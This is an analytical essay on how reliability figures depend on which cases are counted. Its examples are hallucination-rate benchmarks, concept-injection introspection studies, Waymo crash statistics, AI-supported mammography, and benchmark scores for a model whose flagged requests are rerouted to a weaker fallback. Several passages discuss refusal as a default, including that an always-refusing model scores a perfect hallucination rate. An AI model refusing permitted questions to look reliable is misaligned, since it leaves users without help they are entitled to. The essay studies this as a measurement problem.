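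Verma, in *A Relativistic Perspective of Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates the idea with a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every day. It rains on 80% of summer days and 20% of winter days, or half of all days. A Sceptic who knows the season can pay 50p in summer for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, making 30p a day on average, and can sell the same ticket in winter for the same average profit. A Sceptic who doesn't know the season can't profit, even though the forecasts and the weather are the same. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, similarly describe calibration measures in general as measures of how well a given class of tests can distinguish a predictor's picture of the world from the real world.

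On this view, passing a test may only mean that the test was weak. Verma accepts this, and says that tests can show that a forecast is bad but never that it is good. Reliability in this sense is weaker than most buyers would want, but it fits the theorems better than a promise about every individual.

For a detector with a fallback, an obvious test is whether the probabilities are calibrated within each branch. Suppose design B's makers attach a 54.8% probability of being right to every answer, which is calibrated over all its answers. Each time the detector fires, a Sceptic who can read the log would pay 54.8p for a ticket worth £1 if the answer is right, and gain 43.2p on average. Each time the fallback coin decides, the Sceptic would sell the ticket at the same price and gain 4.8p on average. If the makers include "the detector fired" and "the fallback answered" among their groups, multicalibration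 moves the probabilities to about 98% and 50%, and these profits disappear.

Roth and Tolbert allow groups that depend on a model's own output, so the makers can list the branches as groups without deciding whether each branch is a separate process. But the makers have to think of listing them, and the method would treat a group of photographs taken on Wednesdays in the same way. They also have to choose which region the photographs come from, and the corrected probabilities may not hold in other regions.

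## Do language models work as detectors with fallbacks?

Calibrating a system branch by branch requires a record of which branch gave each answer, and language models don't produce one. A language model produces every word by passing the text so far through the same layers of a neural network, and under Lyons's rule this might count as a single process. However, researchers have found parts of these networks that behave much like a detector and a fallback.

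### Refusal as a default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the AI company Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku handles questions about people. The researchers broke the network's internal activity into features, which are patterns that become active for a recognisable kind of input. One group of features, active by default, steers the model towards replying that it can't answer. A familiar name activates other features, which suppress the refusal. The model therefore answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name.

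The known-name features work as a detector, and the refusal is an abstaining fallback. Unlike the barn detector, this one only lets the model go ahead with an answer, which has to come from elsewhere in the network. When the researchers asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. His name was probably familiar enough to switch off the refusal, although the model could not recall any of his papers. The researchers also caused this kind of error on purpose. When they activated the known-name features during the question about Batkin, the model answered that he plays chess.

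Anthropic's method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, so many refusals may work differently. But *Do I Know This Entity?* supports the general picture. It found features that indicate whether a model recognises a particular athlete or film. Strengthening them could make the model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent facts about things it didn't.

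Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know* that a model's internal states reflect whether it is recalling learned patterns, not whether its output is true. If they are right, a stricter known-name detector would reduce invented answers but probably not eliminate them, because some false answers also come from familiar material.

Models don't always fall back on a refusal, either. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) studied what older models did as they became less certain. The models went from inventing facts to rephrasing facts they had already given, and finally to repeating themselves word for word. Larger models in the Pythia family gave more correct facts and more invented ones, and repeated themselves less. Their fallback was therefore harder to notice, because an invented fact looks just like a recalled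 one, while repetition is easy to spot.

### What a hallucination rate counts

Users can tell when a language model's fallback has answered, because the response is a refusal. If the model states a fact instead, they know only that it didn't refuse, and would like to know how often such answers are wrong. The best-known statistic on the subject does not measure that error rate.

It comes from AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) explain in *AA-Omniscience*, the models get short, difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software, with no search tools and an instruction to answer only if confident. Another model then grades each reply. If c replies are correct, p partially correct and i incorrect, and the model abstains from a questions, then

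accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions that the model got right. It is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly. The newsletter article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defined it as incorrect answers divided by total answers, and reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Under that definition, the model's right and wrong answers would add up to 142%. The model actually gave wrong answers to 88% of the remaining 46% of questions, or about 40% of all questions.

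Artificial Analysis introduced *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy. On this version, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%), and Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score (54). Argon's net score is not among the top three, which implies that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

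The table gives other shares, calculated from the published scores. It includes two models from the first round of tests in 2025, which used different questions, so the scores are comparable only within each year. The last column leaves out partially correct answers.

| Model | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
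| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | 59% | 5% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68% | 22% | 69% | 24% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39% | 39% | 64% | 50% |

Carbon has a lower error rate than Fable whichever denominator we use, but the ranking of the two older models depends on the denominator. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a much lower hallucination rate than Grok 4, yet a larger share of its answers were wrong. It abstained from most of the questions it couldn't answer, but it could answer so few that its wrong answers still outnumbered its correct ones. A person reading one of its answers needed the last column, which is close to what Traub and colleagues call selective risk. The hallucination rate differs from both selective risk and their generalized risk, which is given in the column for all questions.

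The effect can be extreme for small models. On the previous set of questions, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, for the small model MiniCPM5-1B. Suppose a model answers 20 questions out of 1,000 and gets 10 right. Its hallucination rate is 10 ÷ 990, or 1%, but half its answers are wrong. On the same questions that MiniCPM5-1B was given, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, although only about a quarter of its answers were wrong.

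A hallucination rate can also rise when a model learns something. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, gets 200 wrong, and abstains from 200. It answered 200 of the 400 questions it didn't get right, so its rate is 50%. If it then learns the answers to 100 of the questions it declined, it still gives 200 wrong answers, but now out of 300, so its rate rises to 67%.

Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. OpenAI's own announcement gave a far lower rate for Astra. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the company first published 4.2% and changed it to 2% within hours. A buyer can't compare 2% with 51% without knowing which questions each test used and what each rate is a percentage of.

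A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in the firm's overall index, with weights of 10% and 5%. The model that always refuses would get zero for accuracy but full marks for its hallucination rate, much as a detector that always outputs "no barn" scores well where barns are rare.

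### Putting a concept into a network

A refusal implies that the model lacks the answer, which is a claim about the model's own state. Researchers have also asked models about their internal states directly, but a model can describe its "thoughts" convincingly by imitating its training text, and an evaluator has nothing to check the description against.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got around this by creating the internal state himself, a method called concept injection. It works as follows:

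1. The researcher records the network's activity after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracts its average activity for other words. The difference is a list of numbers, a vector, that represents the concept of dust.
2. He tells the model that he may inject a "thought" into its network, and asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
3. While the model processes the question and answers, he adds the vector to the activity at one layer of the network, multiplied by a number that sets the strength.
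4. He asks the same question without adding anything, to find out how often the model raises a false alarm.

A trial counts as a success only if the model gives a coherent answer, reports an injection before mentioning the concept, and then names the concept correctly. The order matters because a strong injection can make the model write the concept's name, and the model could then infer the injection from its own text. In one trial, the model denied detecting anything, wrote the word "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about something else, and only then reported an injection.

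Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. Weaker injections often went unreported, and stronger ones produced garbled text. None of Anthropic's released models raised a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, but some versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals raised many. Models trained only to predict text succeeded no more often than their false alarms would explain.

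The wording of the question also mattered. The record of no false alarms comes from a prompt that explained the experiment. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without that explanation, it said yes 20% of the time with no injection and 42% with one. Only 2 of the 50 answers given during an injection suggested that the model had detected the concept.

### Detecting a change without identifying it

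Lindsey's standard for success combines the claim that something was injected with the claim that it was a particular concept, such as dust. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, scored the two claims separately. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, at various layers and strengths. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of its coherent answers, and Llama in up to 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, though there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

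The models were much worse at naming the concept. Qwen got it right in at most 13.9% of trials and Llama in at most 12.9%. Of the 4,733 wrong concepts Qwen named, 3,542 (74.8%) were "apple", and the next most common was "dog". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. The wrong answers tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had injected.

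Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened without detecting what it is. On this view, the models have a detector for the disturbance and fall back on a default when they have to name it. A model that defaults to "apple" would be right if a researcher happened to inject the concept of an apple, but only by luck.

Three further experiments support this separation of detecting from naming. In the first, the researchers put the injected concept's name in the model's earlier reply, replacing its usual "Ok" with, for example, "Bread". This raised the rate of correct naming more than the rate of detection at every layer they tested. For Qwen, the largest gains were 17.7 percentage points for naming and 11.4 for detection. The model still raised no false alarms, so the odd word alone did not make it report an injection. In the second, they stopped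 the injection before Qwen began to answer, and correct naming fell sharply. In the third, correct names came later in the answers than wrong ones, which suggests that a continuing injection gradually pushes the right word into the output.

One reply can therefore contain a reliable claim and an unreliable one. At the layer where Llama did best, it reported 31.7% of the injections and correctly named the concept in 12.9%. Every time it said "yes" in the experiment, there had been an injection, but it then named the right concept only about 41% of the time. An evaluator who scores each reply as a whole would get 41% and might miss that the "yes" was always right.

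Even when a model denied detecting an injection, its middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than they did without an injection. The detector had apparently responded, but later layers reversed this preference and the model gave its default answer of "no".

### Separate scores for "where" and "none"

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced free-form answers with a multiple-choice task. The model sees ten labelled words. The researchers inject a concept at one of them, or at none, and the model must answer with the affected word's label or "none". They score only the first piece of the answer, so the model can't use its own output as a clue, and they don't need another model to grade it.

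| Model | Correct position, when there was an injection | Correct "none", when there was not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing a position at random would be right 10% of the time, so all three models can locate some injections. If injections were rare, combining the two columns into one score would have favoured a program that always answered "none". If one trial in a hundred had an injection, that program would score 99% and Gemma would score 88%.

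Accuracy varied widely around these averages. LLaMA was right in 97% of the trials without an injection when the labels were the letters A to J in order, but in only 13% when they were digits in a random order. The detector and the injections were the same in both cases. Zou and colleagues also tested only concepts that had done well in preliminary trials. That makes sense for studying how the mechanism works, but the scores don't apply to concepts in general, and Buijsman's rule against choosing cases by their success would exclude a range chosen this way.

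Zou and colleagues found two groups of attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. What they call gate heads influence whether the model reports a position at all, and what they call router heads help select the position. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their values from a trial without an injection, the model tended to answer "none" even though the router heads still carried the location. Zou and colleagues also describe work by Macar and colleagues (2026), who found features that produce a negative answer by default and others that suppress those features when there is evidence of an injection. This is the same arrangement as the refusal that a known name switches off.

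### Is it introspection?

Zou and colleagues summarise two objections to the claim that these experiments show a model examining itself. Hahami and colleagues (2025) found that yes-or-no questions about injections partly measure a general shift towards answering "yes", although harder versions with ten sentences avoided this problem. Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that the results are consistent with a generic anomaly detector, and want evidence of a separate process that represents the model's own state.

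Lederman and Mahowald's control questions show that the first objection has some force. At one setting where Qwen detected injections well, an injection also led it to report 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. In another control, 16.3% of its coherent answers affirmed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore rely on the layers where Qwen reported injections in itself clearly more often than it made these false claims. Their case for a real detector is good at those layers but much weaker for the network as a whole.

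Zou and colleagues answer the second objection by arguing that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection, if the report depends on the internal change and the model doesn't simply translate that change into words. Whether we call this introspection doesn't change the hit rate, but it affects what we may expect of the model in other cases. A generic anomaly detector gives little reason to trust a model's account of why it made a decision.

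Evidence about those wider abilities is mixed. Lederman and Mahowald cite an experiment by Binder and colleagues (2025) in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first one's outputs did. They also cite Song and colleagues, who found that some smaller models had no such advantage in reporting their knowledge of language. *Strangers to Themselves* found that models' descriptions of themselves fit other models about as well. Such a description may be accurate, but a model could produce it without any access to its own state.

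Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and says the mechanisms may be shallow and specialised. In his experiments, the model's ability to spot an injected thought was most sensitive to one part of the network, while its ability to recognise words that someone else had put in its reply depended on an earlier part. Success at one task is therefore weak evidence of success at another.

### When "no injection" is almost always right

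These studies examine mechanisms, not the generality problem, so applying the problem to them is an inference. The problem matters here because injections are far more common in experiments than in ordinary conversations, where they almost never occur. Lederman and Mahowald's prompt, which follows Lindsey's, tells the model to expect an injection in half the trials.

Suppose a model reports 20% of injections and raises a false alarm in 1% of trials with no injection. Lindsey's 100 trials without a false alarm don't rule out that 1% rate, since a model with that rate would produce the same result about 37% of the time.

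| Cases with an injection | "Yes" reports that are right | "No" reports that are right | "No" reports that are right if the model always says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 55% | 50% |
| 10% | 69% | 91.8% | 90% |
| 1% | 17% | 99.2% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 99.92% | 99.9% |

In the bottom row, "no" is right 99.92% of the time, but it only lowers the chance of an injection from 0.1% to 0.08%.

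If reliability requires being right 90% of the time, Llama's "yes" answers are reliable in the experiment and its "no" answers are not. The reverse is true when only one case in a thousand has an injection. Even when Llama correctly detected an injection, it named the injected concept correctly less than 90% of the time.

A company that wanted to use such reports to detect tampering would have to count the cases with an injection separately. This model would miss 80% of those cases in every row.

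## Which cases are counted for driverless cars, cancer screening and rerouted chatbots?

Researchers who inject concepts into a language model can decide how many trials contain an injection, but nobody can decide how often each kind of case comes up once a system is deployed. Road workers close lanes and chatbot users ask whatever they like, so anyone who publishes a reliability score for such a system has to decide which cases to count.

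### The conditions a driverless car is built for

Makers of driverless cars settle part of the reference class when they design the car, by choosing its operational design domain. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the current edition of the J3016 standard, defines this domain as the operating conditions in which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". A domain might be the streets of one city in dry weather.

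The standard also defines a fallback, which begins when the system fails or the car leaves its domain. The user or the system then either keeps driving or brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", typically a safe stop. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) says this condition is meant to reduce the risk of a crash when the car can't or shouldn't finish its trip. An earlier edition of the standard, from SAE International (2016), notes that driving and fallback are distinct functions and that a system capable of one may be incapable of the other. For example, some systems can drive themselves within their domain but may need a person to take over when they leave it. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel has to manage the fallback itself.

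According to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, a developer has to show that the car drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. We can treat these as three scores with different denominators. The first covers driving within the defined conditions, the second covers exits from those conditions, and the third covers the exits that the car detected. A car could do very well on the first and badly on the other two.

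The third score also requires a definition of a safe state. A 2022 article from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society criticises the standard's minimal risk condition as ambiguous. A car that stops in a traffic lane has ended its trip, but it may have put the people in the car behind in more danger.

### How Waymo built its human comparison

The robotaxi company Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five American urban areas without a human driver. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 Waymo estimates human drivers would have had. For crashes with serious or fatal injuries, the reduction was 95%.

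The human figure depends on several choices:

1. Waymo took police crash records and mileage from the counties where it operates. It kept only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that its cars use, and left out freeways.
2. It counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. An average crash in police records involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would have cut the human rate by almost half.
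3. It raised the human injury rate because drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police.
4. It gave more weight to the parts of each county where its own cars drive most.

These choices are reasonable, but they affect the result. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%. Location matters even more. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco is 90% below the local human benchmark of 6.71 per million miles, but only 66% below the Phoenix benchmark of 1.95.

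Crashes are generally more frequent late at night, but Waymo couldn't adjust for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. That is appropriate for estimating how Waymo changes current road safety, but a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver would want a different comparison. Waymo knows of no public data for comparing its cars with taxis.

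Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent study with less uniform results, in which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analyzed about 50 million driverless miles. Across four areas, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did, but in Austin their rate was higher. Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. Both results can be correct, because the institute counted a wider class of crashes and its data ended in 2024.

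### Freeways and closed lanes

The 82% reduction applies only to surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo began freeway service in California in November 2025. A freeway passenger therefore could not rely on the 82% figure, however many surface-street miles it was based on.

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and that Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

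Waymo had tried to fix this problem before. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the company paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, after the cars had failed to recognise construction zones and closed ramps. The recall filing, which Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) quotes, also lists a second cause, which is that the cars sometimes put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards. A failure to recognise the zone is a missed detection, but a car with the wrong priorities might recognise the zone and drive in anyway, and a better detector would not fix that. The regulator has accordingly asked for evidence that the cars can both detect such situations and respond to them safely.

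Waymo said the construction zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. They would therefore not have added to a count of injury crashes, even if Waymo had included freeways. The miles driven through the closure would have counted as miles without a crash. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its car. If a Waymo stopped suddenly and two cars behind it hit each other, the comparison would not include that crash.

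We could regard a closed lane as outside Waymo's operational design domain or as a hazard that the car should handle within it. If it is outside, Waymo has some reason to exclude closed lanes from its driving score, but must then include them when it measures how well the cars detect and handle leaving the domain.

### One radiologist or two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram taken for breast cancer screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compared this with an arrangement in which AI helps decide how many radiologists are needed. They randomly assigned 105,934 women to one or the other.

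In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9 and two read each one scored 10, so a score of 10 triggered the more careful procedure. About 90% of the mammograms got a single reading, and the total number of readings fell by 44%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

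The main results depend on interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Sensitivity, the medical name for recall, is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published figures.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
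|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers in the denominator per 1,000 women | 7.9 | 6.7 |

Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group has more in its denominator. Chance may explain some of the difference. The AI-supported readings probably also found cancers of a kind that went undiagnosed in the other group during the two years. Some would have caused symptoms later, so finding them early may help the patient. Others might never have caused harm, but finding them raises sensitivity too.

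The rate of interval cancers is a more direct test of whether screening misses fewer dangerous tumours. It was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that screening with AI was no more than 20% worse, and the result meets that standard but does not establish that screening with AI is better.

### Whose sensitivity is it?

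The 80.5% measures the software and the radiologists together. A tumour that the software scored 3 counts as a success if the radiologist spotted it, and one that it scored 10 counts as a failure if both radiologists dismissed it. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so their judgements partly depended on it.

A clinic could not claim the Swedish trial's result if it let the software clear low-scoring mammograms without a radiologist. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the software alone correctly classifies most cancers found at screening, but only about half of interval cancers. It also describes a different trial, in which two radiologists worked without seeing the software's results and the software acted as a third reader. Even the Swedish arrangement might do better or worse with other radiologists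 and patients, which is a question of what Ratti and Zuchowski call use-reliability.

The improvement in sensitivity was consistent across ages and levels of breast density. A woman can use those results because she can know her age and density before her mammogram is read, but they are observed averages and don't guarantee a particular sensitivity for each group. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. That result can't help a woman choose a form of screening, because she can't know which type she has before the diagnosis. It does offer some reassurance about the extra cancers in the denominator, since in-situ cancers are more likely to be harmless.

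A breakdown by branch could look very different from these subgroups. Suppose that 80 of 100 cancers had a score of 10 and the radiologists found 76 of them, while the other 20 had lower scores and the radiologists found 5. Overall sensitivity would be 81%, but it would be 95% in the branch with a score of 10 and 25% in the branch with lower scores. A low score would still be good news for a woman, because the nine-tenths of women who received one would have only 20 of the 100 cancers.

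### A score for the model or for the service

In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that include separate AI classifiers, which look for requests about certain subjects, including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When they flag a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests. Here the detector triggers the weaker model's answer, which Anthropic calls the fallback, and the stronger model handles everything else.

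The newsletter article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how evaluators disagreed about whether to count the answers that Opus gave in Fable's score. Artificial Analysis counted them. The testing company Vals AI published one set of scores that counted them and another that treated every refusal by Fable as a failure. On its overall index, Fable scored 75.14% under the first method and 74.92% under the second. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved Fable from second place to 94th.

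A later version gives a fuller example. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that a fallback model assisted with 195 of the 262 tasks in a test called SRE Bench. We can calculate three scores from its figures:

| Tasks counted | Passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, allowing help from the fallback | 60 of 262 | 22.9% |
| All tasks, with assisted tasks as failures | 28 of 262 | 10.7% |
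| Only tasks without the fallback | 28 of 67 | 41.8% |

The first score suits someone who buys a service that reroutes flagged requests automatically. The second suits a software developer who has not switched on the fallback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that rerouting was not automatic by default in the company's interface for developers, so a flagged request could go unanswered. The third score comes closest to measuring the model itself, but the 67 remaining tasks may be easier than the others.

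One way to deal with this last problem is to compare rival models on the same remaining tasks, as another test, Agents' Last Exam, did. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed without Opus. On the same tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. But this comparison leaves out the subjects in which a Fable user is most likely to get the weaker model.

Anthropic also offers selected customers Mythos, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page for the current model, mostly gives scores with the safeguards on, but its cybersecurity rows give results for Mythos 5.2. The page labels these rows clearly, but a customer who misses the labels might expect Fable to do work that it would pass to an older model.

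Evaluators can separate the branches only if they can tell which model answered. Anthropic's apps notify users when a different model answers, but the programming tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

### Weighting cases by expected use

The share of rerouted work varied from under 5% of ordinary sessions to 74% of the tasks in SRE Bench. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded that about 8% of the tasks on its own index were rerouted, most of them science questions. Software engineers have a standard way to choose among such mixtures, called an operational profile, which lists the kinds of use a program will have and how often each is expected. The program's reliability in use is then a weighted average, like the overall score of the barn software, with these frequencies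 as the weights.

Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time when its main model answers and 70% of the time when the fallback does. If an accountancy firm expects the classifiers to flag 2% of its requests, the chatbot's reliability for that firm is 89.6%. For a biology laboratory that expects them to flag 60%, it is 78%. Each customer can calculate a definite reliability for its own mix of requests without claiming that this mix is the correct one for everybody.

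The profile also guides testing. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue that testers waste effort looking for inputs that fool a neural network but will hardly ever occur in use. They propose searching for misleading inputs that users are likely to meet. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) combines the profile with evidence about a classifier's robustness. This fills a gap in Buijsman's proposal, which counts similar inputs without fixing how many of each kind to include.

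But a profile is a forecast, and use can change. If there are two branches and only their shares change, an error of *d* in the expected share changes the overall score by *d* times the gap between the branches' scores, so it has no effect if both branches are equally good. If the classifiers flagged 80% of the laboratory's requests instead of 60%, its score would fall by 0.2 × 20, or 4 points. A company can therefore calculate in advance how much a wrong forecast would change the score.

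This calculation fails when a new kind of use appears. A profile based on Waymo's early years of city driving would have given freeways no weight, and adjusting the other weights could not have shown how the cars would behave at a closed freeway lane. Reliability within a category can also change. "Freeway driving" covers both open roads and construction sites, and a score measured on open roads is weak evidence of reliability at construction sites.

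Past use is also an uncertain guide to demand, because the system influences how people use it. Biologists who keep getting the weaker model may take their questions elsewhere. The share of rerouted requests would then fall and the service's measured reliability would rise, even though the service had not improved for biologists. The provider can also change which requests it reroutes. Anthropic has since adjusted Fable's biology safeguards to reduce false alarms, so an old profile may be wrong even for a customer whose questions have stayed the same.

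Finally, the weights reflect how often each case occurs, regardless of how much harm it causes. If one freeway mile in 10,000 passed through a construction closure and a car drove into every closure, it could still handle 99.99% of its miles correctly. California's regulator considered construction zones separately from other miles and made handling them safely a condition of returning to the freeway.
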